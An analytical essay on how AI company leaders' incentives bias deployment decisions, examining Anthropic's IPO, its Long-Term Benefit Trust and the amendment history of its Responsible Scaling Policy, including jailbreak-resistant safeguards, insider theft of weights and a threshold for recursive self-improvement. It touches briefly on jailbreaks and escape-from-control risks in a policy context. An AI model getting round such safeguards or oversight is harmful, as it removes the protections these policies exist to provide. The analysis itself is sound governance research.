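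Insiders' incentives also depend on when they can sell their shares. According to The Tech Portal, the co-founders and other large holders must keep their shares for up to 365 days, and most other existing holders for up to 180, but non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. Someone who must hold for a year stands to lose money if a release goes badly wrong within that year, but losses from harm that takes three years to appear would fall on whoever owns the shares by then.

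### Deriving the bias

The previous section assumed the bias. We can also derive it from how much of the benefit and the harm leaders take into account. The derivation is an inference from the standard model, and its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose access a brings the public a benefit of V·a and a harm of ½H·a², where V scales the benefit and H the harm. The harm grows faster than the benefit because the first users to get access are the easiest to vet and monitor. The public's net gain is greatest when the extra benefit from a little more access, V, equals the extra harm, H·a, so the public wants a = V/H, which is θ in the earlier notation.

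Leadership captures a share μ (mu) of the benefit and bears a share λ (lambda) of the harm. It maximizes μV·a − ½λH·a², so it wants

a = (μ/λ) × V/H.

If μ = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, leadership wants three times as much access as the public does, up to full release. If the public would release a model at 0.2, leadership would release it at 0.6.

The best cap follows from the same balancing argument as before. Suppose H is the same for every model and θ = V/H is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A cap of c binds when 3θ is greater than c. The average θ in those cases is (1 + c/3)/2, and setting this equal to c gives c = 0.6. For any ratio r = μ/λ of at least 1, the best cap is r/(2r − 1).

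| μ/λ | Best cap | Public's expected loss with that cap | Expected loss with full discretion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.021 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.037 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.053 | 0.148 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.075 | 0.270 |

Losses are in the same squared units as in the previous section. Fixing access at 0.5 for every model gives a loss of 0.083. Once the ratio passes 2, the public would therefore do better with this fixed level, which ignores what leaders know, than with letting them choose access freely. The cap never drops below 0.5, however strongly leaders gain from deploying, because a cap that always binds amounts to a fixed level of access, and the best fixed level is 0.5.

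An executive's bias depends on the ratio between the share of the benefit that reaches the company and the share of the harm that does, not on the size of his shareholding. An executive who owns 1% of a company receives 1% of its profits and suffers 1% of its losses. Doubling his stake doubles both, so he cares more about the decision but prefers the same level of access.

There are reasons to expect that difference to be large. Customers keep much of a model's value, which lowers μ, but some of what a company earns from a release is business taken from rivals, which raises μ because it benefits the company and not the public. The harm from a cyberattack or an engineered disease falls mostly on people who have no dealings with the developer, which keeps λ low.

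Limited liability makes this worse for the largest harms, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. If a company worth $2 trillion caused $20 trillion of damage and a court held it liable for all of it, its shareholders would bear at most a tenth of the damage, and they would lose nothing more if the damage were greater.

This changes where the bias is largest. With a constant ratio of 3, the gap between leadership and the public is small for the most dangerous models, since leadership wants 0.15 where the public wants 0.05. McGovern and colleagues' result would then suggest leaving those models largely to leadership. But if λ falls to 0.02 for a model that could do more damage than the company could ever pay for, the ratio becomes 15 and leadership wants 0.75 for the same model. So the case for strict limits on the most dangerous models depends heavily on whether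 leaders expect a catastrophe to hurt them in ways other than a lower share price.

### What holds leaders back

Leaders might well suffer in other ways. A chief executive can die in a pandemic, and most people don't want to be responsible for one. Anthropic says in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). This is weak evidence of concern by itself, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, even thinks the company plays down the danger in its prospectus. But Amodei was working on AI risk in 2016, long before Anthropic existed, which is harder to explain as legal caution.

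If leaders also put a weight w on everything that happens to the public, good and bad, they want (μ + w)/(λ + w) times V/H. With w = 0.2 and the earlier shares, the ratio falls from 3 to about 1.7, and the best cap rises from 0.6 to about 0.71. Concern for the public reduces the bias, but it would have to be very strong to remove it.

Reputation matters partly because it affects recruitment. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people and that many joined because of some responsible practice. A company known for a disaster would presumably lose such people first. Leaders also face some legal risk. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. The lawsuit will raise λ only if leaders think they might lose, and how courts will treat such a claim is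 very uncertain. California's fines are too small to raise λ much.

Customers don't reliably reward caution. In a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, which Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei says that Anthropic's filters against biological misuse block many legitimate requests, and that rivals compete with Anthropic by advertising looser ones. He lists the filters among several costly choices, including delaying the general release of its Mythos models by months and refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. Mowshowitz agrees that the choices were expensive but suspects that other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. For now, the motive doesn't much affect the size of the bias, because a company that accepts a delay to protect its reputation behaves like one with a higher λ. The motive would matter more if the reputational reward for caution disappeared.

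Going public could strengthen or weaken leaders' incentive to deploy. Legal experts told NPR that commercial pressure may cloud safety decisions that hurt the share price, such as delaying a risky model. Amodei said on the day of the listing that the money strengthens the company's resolve, and that it "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A company with ample cash can indeed afford to wait, and one worth $2 trillion has more to lose from a disaster than a start-up does. But a daily share price shows employees and investors what each delay costs, and it doesn't show the benefit of avoiding an accident.

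### The race to the top

Amodei also gives a non-financial reason to keep Anthropic at the front, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He argues that other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, that responsible practices attract talented people and so push rivals to match those practices, and that detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times.

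Amodei thinks this approach works better for the leading company because it has more influence over the others, though he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. His evidence is mostly his own experience, and he isn't a neutral observer of it. Among other criticisms, Calvin cited a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". That is a stronger claim than Amodei makes in his essay, where he says the approach still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

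Suppose each unit of access brings a further public benefit W because it keeps the careful company in front. Someone who believes this and cares only about the public wants access of (V + W)/H, which is higher than the best level without W. If the belief is correct, the public should want the same level, so the belief creates no bias.

If the belief is wrong and W is really zero, the same well-meaning leader wants too much access for every model. The excess is W/H, using the W the leader believes in, and it is the constant bias of the standard model. If this bias is 0.2, the best cap is 0.8, even though the leader has no selfish motive. Greater concern for the public doesn't help, because that concern is why the leader wants the extra access. If being ahead mainly accelerates rivals, the true W is negative and the bias is larger.

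Leaders who believe their company should be in front so that it can set an example also have a reason to take safeguards seriously, because a carelessly released model wouldn't be an example worth copying. Taken at face value, the belief makes them keener both to build and release strong models and to protect them well. It would therefore do the most damage in a close case, where adequate safeguards aren't ready and waiting would mean losing the lead. Leaders also benefit from believing that their company should be in front, which is a reason to want someone else to check the belief.

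### What boards and trusts can change

A board can try to change what leaders want by changing their pay. In the model, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.15 cuts the ratio from 3 to 2, and lowering μ from 0.3 to 0.2 does the same. A board could make leaders hold their shares for many years, or forfeit some of them after a serious safety failure. Taking away half of a founder's shares would leave the ratio unchanged, because μ and λ would both halve. Ordinary salaries and bonuses are unlikely to matter much to someone with more than $20 billion in stock.

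The alternative is to give power to people with no stake. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The share has no economic rights, and Anthropic intends the trustees to be financially disinterested, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In the model, a trustee who gains nothing from a release but cares about the public has a ratio of 1.

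The Trust has less control over the board than "a majority" suggests. It elects three of the seven directors outright. It nominates a fourth, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of a nominating committee that the founders will probably control, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a summary of an Associated Press report. The founders effectively choose the other three, because a company they own holds 50.1% of the ordinary vote. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant and the chief executive could break a tied vote. If that rule still applies after the listing, leaving one of the four seats empty would give the deciding vote to the chief executive, whom the Trust is supposed to check.

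The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it has to act through the directors it elects. It can also stop some company decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The Trust can also learn what is going on through the board's safety and risk committee, whose members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, are both directors it elected.

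The founders can abolish the Trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a fight over whether to hold back a model. Any one founder can block abolition, but the founders and employees have the most money in the company, so the bias that the Trust exists to correct is strongest among those who can abolish it.

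Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. This makes it easier for directors to defend a costly delay but doesn't oblige them to choose one. Experts quoted in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society.

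OpenAI has the same legal form, but a non-profit oversees it. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has controlled the company through its power to appoint and remove directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions to that restructuring. Directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they make decisions about safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require further safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it.

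On paper, the committee has a stronger power than the Trust, because it can stop a particular model without replacing anyone. The Foundation is less impartial, however. It received about a quarter of the company's shares in the restructuring, so its charitable budget grows with the share price, and at that time nearly all of its directors also sat on the company's board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, received no shares. Any bias he has must come from something other than equity, such as the wish to win or a belief like Amodei's about who ought to be in front, and a longer lock-up or a different pay package would do little about that.

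## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from fixed limits to argued judgment

Anthropic sets limits on its leaders in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has published in nine versions since September 2023. In version 1.0, Anthropic chose both the tests and the safeguards in advance. From October 2024, it argued case by case that a model was far enough from danger, but if the argument failed, the consequences were still fixed. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also used judgment to decide most of the consequences.

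### If-then commitments

Anthropic built the early versions of the policy on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain ability, Anthropic would introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). All its models started at ASL-2, which includes a usage policy, training to refuse harmful requests, and enough security to stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is for more dangerous models, such as one that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to fill in the details once it knew more about such models.

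Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) has the most detailed rules of this period. Anthropic ran quick tests on its models and did a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model met this standard after either six months of accumulated post-training improvements or a fourfold gain in effective compute, equivalent to training with four times as much computing power. At Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold yearly growth for 2018 to 2024, a fourfold gain takes a little under five months.

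In the full assessment, Anthropic had to make a positive case that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold. It promised to act as though the model had crossed any threshold for which it couldn't make that case. This put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to release the model.

A model above the weapons threshold needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had to have testers attack the system and show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from it. It also had to protect the model's weights from criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies, though not from governments that specifically targeted the company. It expected this security work to take roughly 5–10% of its employees.

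If the safeguards weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some responses or storing the weights on an isolated network. If interim measures weren't good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and, if it couldn't secure the weights, delete them. It would also pause training of any model with comparable or greater abilities until it had ASL-3 security.

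The delegation set that these rules imply looks roughly like this.

| What Anthropic can show | What leadership may do |
| --- | --- |
| The model is well below every threshold | Choose any level of access, with ASL-2 safeguards |
| It can't rule out the ASL-3 weapons threshold, but it has ASL-3 safeguards or an equivalent | Choose any level of access that those safeguards support |
| It can't rule out the ASL-3 weapons threshold, and it has no adequate safeguards | Keep the model from users, and delete the weights if they aren't secure |
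| The model has reached a threshold that needs ASL-4 | No training or release until Anthropic has defined the safeguards and met them |

The cap therefore rose with the quality of the safeguards, and leadership could gain more access by building better ones. Ball and Gao similarly forbid middling options to make effort worthwhile. Here the forbidden option was to release a dangerous model with ordinary protection. In the post that introduced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says the policy did work this way, citing the classifiers it developed to meet ASL-3, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic is judging its own policy, but the classifiers exist and some other companies have built similar ones.

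The bottom row is the weak point. For the most dangerous models, the policy only promised that limits would be written later, by the same people they would restrain.

Version 1.0 had left less to argument. Anthropic specified the tests beforehand, ran them every three months, and was meant to leave a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted on its policy updates page that it had fallen short of the exact wording in four ways (Anthropic, 2026). For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and in one domain it hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. In response, it extended the interval to six months and stopped requiring a precise margin, explaining that rushing makes tests worse and that it couldn't estimate the margin confidently. These reasons are sensible, and the lapses were probably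 harmless. But in both cases Anthropic changed the rule to fit what it had done, as one would expect when rewriting a limit is the easiest way past it.

### ASL-3 in practice

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It later explained that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. It applied the stricter safeguards in such cases, as its default required.

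This is the best evidence that the early policy affected a real decision. But Anthropic also says it could implement ASL-3 at reasonable cost, so the episode doesn't show what leadership would have done if the same rule had kept a finished model off the market for months.

Anthropic also loosened the ASL-3 security standard that month. Until then, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the insiders Anthropic had to guard against. On 14 May, in version 2.2, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer covered the employees best placed to steal a model. The thresholds did not change from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025),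 so the edit loosened only the safeguards.

Version 2.2 still describes ASL-2 as the standard for all Anthropic's models, so Anthropic must have activated ASL-3 in the last 17 days of the month. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely through a jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft. It also argued that employees didn't change the risk much, because few of them would be able to steal a model.

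The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic's explanation doesn't address the risk that one employee could publish the weights and give everyone a model without safeguards at once. Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic could have met the older wording in time. If it couldn't, leadership changed a limit just before it would have constrained the company. Otherwise, the edit may only have corrected a standard that was stricter than intended.

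### What version 3 changed

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy completely. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a table that lists four dangerous abilities and puts Anthropic's own plan for each next to its recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to the plans, but writes that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations on its own. Its main reason is that a pause by one careful company might make the world less safe if its rivals carried on.

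Anthropic's plans are similar to its recommendations for weapons that rely on existing knowledge. It promises to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, and expects this to satisfy its recommendation. The plans and recommendations differ more for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic recommends safeguards that even well-resourced attackers couldn't reliably defeat, which would probably mean security at the fourth of the five levels used by RAND, a research organization. Its own plan is to apply ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use and share warnings and policy ideas with governments. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic plans a long list of security and monitoring projects but says it can't guarantee safety by itself.

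The table also covers fewer dangers than before. The weapons thresholds in version 2.2 included radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic said that the ability to carry out cyberattacks might need a threshold later. Version 3.0 has no row for any of these, and neither does Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

Earlier versions of the policy listed controls, but Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" instead. For known chemical and biological weapons, a developer should argue convincingly that neither its products nor theft of its model weights would make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says this argument would probably need evidence that the safeguards are hard to jailbreak, among other things. This is close to what engineers call a safety case, a structured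 argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. Anthropic says it made the change because fixed lists of controls for future models proved too rigid.

That seems right, since nobody in 2023 could have written a good list of controls for the models of 2026. But how strict a standard of argument is depends on who judges the arguments. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate, but for now Anthropic's leaders judge their own.

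The new policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals toward which Anthropic grades its own progress. Anthropic says these goals are not "hard commitments". It may change them, though it promises to try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one of its goals almost three months early. In February 2026, Anthropic set out to match or beat its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks, at breaking its own chemical and biological safeguards. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of success. It built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it had run between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. The goal seems to have been demanding, but Anthropic designed the comparison and judged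 the result itself, and nothing in the policy would have stopped it from releasing a model if it had missed the goal.

The other new requirement is that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards, discuss whether its models have crossed any threshold, and explain whether and why the benefits justify the risks. It also promises to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. Anthropic can now publish a finding that a model is significantly dangerous and still release it without necessarily breaking the policy. Under version 2.2, it had promised to keep risks below acceptable levels.

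### Who decides

Anthropic's staff draft each Risk Report and collect internal criticism. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or release that follow from it. The same two people also made the final decision under version 2.2.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust now learn of decisions later. Under version 2.2, the two officers had to share a decision to deploy with both bodies before moving forward, so a director could object before the release. The officers now share the decision promptly after approving the Risk Report.

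The board and the Trust gained a stronger power over decisions to go ahead in which marginal risk analysis plays a major part. In those cases, both must approve the Risk Report. Marginal risk is the risk a developer adds given the models others have already released. The argument that this added risk is low is tempting to leaders who want to release a model, so it makes sense to require other people's consent.

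However, the wording leaves leadership some room. Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk played a "major role", and the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy. The required consent is tied to the Risk Report, which may be months away when a new model is ready. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of the model's risks, but the policy doesn't explicitly require the board and the Trust to approve that analysis.

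Outside reviewers are a further check. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Reviewers can't have a financial stake in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They see a nearly complete version of the report and can publish their disagreements. A review is compulsory when a report leaves out important information and covers a "highly capable" model, one that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each declare that a report leaves out too much, so leadership can't prevent a review by denying that it does.

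METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows that outside reviewers do disagree with Anthropic in public. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, though METR could reveal that it had done so. METR published the review in November, more than two months after the report came out in August, so a review on that schedule may affect Anthropic's next decision but comes too late to affect the one it examines.

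Employees can also report suspected breaches to more than one person, including an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance were to see the complete Risk Report. Since July, Anthropic has promised it to at least 200 employees, under 4% of its workforce, and gives the others a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic says some of the information is now too sensitive to share so widely.

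The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose any change to the policy, and the board must approve it. The board must consult the Trust, but the policy doesn't let the Trust block a change. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to publish a new version before it took effect, but it may now publish one on the day it takes effect.

### The amendment record

The last column of this table is an interpretation.

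| Version | In force from | Main changes | Leadership's discretion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy, with tests specified in advance | Sets the starting point |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Arguments replace specified tests; ability to replicate autonomously now triggers more testing, not stricter safeguards; new threshold for AI research | Mostly wider |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programs; drops the promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Mixed |
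| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from ASL-3 security | Wider |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Separates plans from recommendations; adds the Roadmap and Risk Reports | Much wider, with more disclosure |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; notes that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit | Little change |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives the Trust powers over external review | Narrower |
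| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel weapons; changes when Anthropic must analyze a model between Risk Reports | Mixed |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold; fewer staff see complete reports; Anthropic must disclose redactions | Mixed |

The latest version of the Responsible Scaling Policy in METR's collection of company policies is 3.4. Revisions have become more frequent, with one in the first 18 months and four in the 19 weeks after version 3.0. The faster pace means little by itself, because a new policy needs corrections and one of the recent revisions reduced leadership's discretion.

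The change to the novel weapons threshold shows how hard it can be to tell whether an amendment is stricter. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team of experts to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The bar for capability is now higher, because the model must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the bar for damage is lower, because damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough. Somebody would have to apply both definitions to the same series of models to find out which one they meet first.

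### What each clause does to leadership

Some clauses remove options from leadership, some make options more costly, and some only oblige Anthropic to tell people what it did.

| Effect | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removes actions | No release above a threshold without the required safeguards or an equivalent; no training of comparable models without ASL-3 security | No weakening of ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons; delays for highly capable models in two situations that depend on rivals |
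| Raises the departure cost | Written reports that argue for each decision; notice to the board and the Trust before release; a channel for staff to report breaches | Board and Trust approval when marginal risk matters; external review; public grading of goals; complete reports to at least 200 staff |
| Requires only disclosure | Summaries of the reports at release; notice to the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 | Regular Risk Reports; analyses of much stronger models; an explanation of why benefits justify risks; a list of changed safeguards |

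A few clauses belong in more than one row. The requirement for approval by the board and the Trust removes an option if they refuse, and otherwise only takes time and effort. Anthropic also promises either to keep to the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report or to report how it has departed from them, so leadership can choose whether the clause is a limit or a duty to explain.

Between the two versions, Anthropic moved much of its policy down the table. Disclosure can still restrain leaders if employees, investors or regulators are willing to react to what they read, but the employees and investors own shares that might lose value in a delay.

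### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics object most to Anthropic dropping its commitment to stop. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic broke promises other people had relied on, and in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* he reprints a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that includes a similar one. Calvin writes that version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about risk.

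In version 2.2, Anthropic called the policy a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The policy also explained how the board could amend it. A careful reader would have expected some flexibility, but probably not the removal of the rule.

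Anthropic says that the situation it worries about, in which careless rivals race ahead of a developer that has paused, "has not yet arisen". So it rewrote the policy before that happened, without relying on the footnote's exception. Rewriting early is more honest than waiting until a model is ready and then finding an excuse. But if Anthropic rewrote the policy because the promise had started to look burdensome, this is the kind of change that committing in advance is meant to prevent.

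Anthropic's explanation starts with the thresholds, which proved ambiguous because testing can't yet settle whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

This is new information, but it does little to justify giving leadership more freedom. Version 2.2 already covered ambiguity by treating a model as dangerous when its risk was uncertain, and Anthropic says it took that precaution. Anthropic complains that uncertainty made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act. If Anthropic's leaders are as unsure as everyone else, there is less to gain from letting them choose.

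Anthropic also argues that a single company may be unable to meet the requirements at the higher safety levels, and that governments have been slower to help than it hoped. It cites RAND's view that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible". It could have written easy requirements for ASL-4 and ASL-5, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

This is a better reason, because a limit that nobody can meet is a ban, and a ban on one careful company might achieve little. However, Anthropic says it recognized this difficulty when it wrote the original policy, so only the governments' slowness is new. A commitment to stop also matters most when adequate safeguards can't be achieved.

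Anthropic's leaders have since held back despite having wide discretion, which gives some support to people who trust leaders with more flexibility. On 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its safeguards. He said the delay was proactive and not a response to an incident. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. But 14 days is far short of the 60 to 90 that Amodei himself recommends, and the people who announced these steps can reverse them.

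Anthropic seems to have given up a real limit, as its critics say, but the company also seems right that it might have had to stop if it had kept the old wording. They still disagree about whether stopping alone would have done more good than harm.

### Both generations against the five tests

Version 2.2 barred Anthropic from releasing a model above the weapons threshold with only ordinary protection, which its leaders might well have wanted to do. Version 3.4 keeps that limit for chemical and biological weapons. For other dangers, it rules out no level of access except in the two situations that depend on rivals. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that does not commit it to doing so.

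Limits should also be tighter where leaders gain most from going ahead. Version 2.2 pointed in this direction, since it was to require stricter safeguards as models became more capable, though Anthropic never finished writing the stricter levels. In version 3.4, the recommendations become much more demanding as capabilities grow, but the company's plans become only somewhat more demanding. The rule on marginal risk partly makes up for this, because leaders can't use the marginal-risk argument without the consent of the board and the Trust. They will mostly need that argument when competition is fierce, which is probably when their bias is strongest.

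In both version 2.2 and version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a model has met a threshold. The officer works under the chief executive and presumably owns shares, so isn't much of an independent check. Version 2.2 partly made up for this by counting doubtful cases as dangerous. Version 3.4 has better outside review, but the reviewers can't overrule anyone.

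Company leaders don't always choose the convenient answer. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. This is encouraging, but the declaration required fairly little of the company. Under version 2.2 of the policy, a comparable ability would have required at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic had not yet defined.

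Departure cost is harder to assess. For most releases under version 3.4, leaders have to write a public justification that their staff and sometimes outside experts will criticize. That is a small burden next to the revenue a month's delay could lose, and the policy imposes no personal penalty on anyone who releases too early. Anthropic also seems to have withstood the loss of reputation from rewriting the policy, since its revenue kept growing quickly afterwards and investors still bought its shares in November. Some of the damage may have been less visible, such as people deciding not to work there.

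Both versions let leadership and the board, which the Trust only partly controls, rewrite the policy. Anthropic could require the Trust's consent, or a notice period, for any change that loosens a limit, and let stricter rules take effect at once. Even a one-month notice period would have kept the older rule on insiders in force when Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. The company would have had to meet that rule or explain publicly why it couldn't.

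## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The company itself had written the threshold, revised it twice that year, assessed the evidence and decided that the threshold had been met. Outsiders can follow the episode fairly closely because Anthropic was about to list its shares and had given METR access to internal data.

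The threshold concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then help build better ones. Anthropic worries that the other dangers its policy covers could then develop very quickly.

### Substitution and acceleration

In March 2025, Anthropic split its original threshold for AI research into one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. The current policy has a single threshold, which covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security, such as robotics or weapons development. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, which is easier to assess and probably suits its models best.

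Anthropic can meet the threshold by substitution or by acceleration. Substitution would mean that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Substitution seems some way off. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that by August Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction, with human oversight, in 26% of the research work that Anthropic measured. That share had risen from below 1% in February, but Claude had not reached full autonomy in any measured area.

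Acceleration means that AI capabilities are improving at least twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for an effective scale-up of 3 × 3, or 9-fold. Two normal years give 9 × 9, or 81-fold, so a company that has doubled its pace gets an 81-fold scale-up in one year. An 18-fold scale-up in one year is only about 1.3 times the normal pace, even though 18 is twice 9, and a 27-fold scale-up is 1.5 times the normal pace.

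Anthropic also warns against confusing doubled progress with doubled researcher productivity, because the second may not produce the first. A doubling of progress counts only if automation, rather than more staff or computing power, could plausibly explain a substantial part of it, and if continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect", so the company can treat the threshold as met before it sees the doubling. This wording later mattered a great deal.

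### Rewriting the definition

Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July. In the changelog for version 3.1, it describes the April edits as mostly clarifications but acknowledges that some changes to this threshold were substantive. It says it made them to better reflect what it had meant in version 3.0. The changelog doesn't list the words that changed.

The July revision, Version 3.4, is easier to follow. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compared the company's pace only with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 adds a comparison with the fastest pace the company has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Anthropic also replaced the condition that continuing the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration with one that this "seems likely".

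Suppose Anthropic's best sustained pace before AI helped was 9-fold a year. Suppose also that a shortage of chips or data would now hold it to 3-fold, and that AI brings it back to 9-fold. Under the April wording, Anthropic has doubled its pace, because a 9-fold year equals two 3-fold years. Under the July wording it hasn't, because it would also need to double its old record, which means reaching 81-fold a year.

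Anthropic says it changed the wording because of cases like this one. If AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, there is a strong argument that progress will continue at the same rate, but Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. It admits this has been difficult to define.

The reasoning is sensible, but both July changes make the threshold harder to meet. They took effect on 8 July, one week before the cut-off date for the Risk Report in which Anthropic said it hadn't met the threshold. The timing may be innocent, since a company has good reason to check a definition before applying it. Still, Anthropic changed the definition shortly before judging for itself whether it had met the threshold.

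### What the evidence showed

METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research low, but with noticeably less confidence, according to the ai.rud.is post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One problem was that its models now did so well on its best tests that the tests could no longer measure much.

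Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. Benzinga was among the outlets that led with this (*Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). Anthropic was fairly confident that a speed-up in 2025 had come from causes other than AI, but Zinner quotes it as believing that its models were a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

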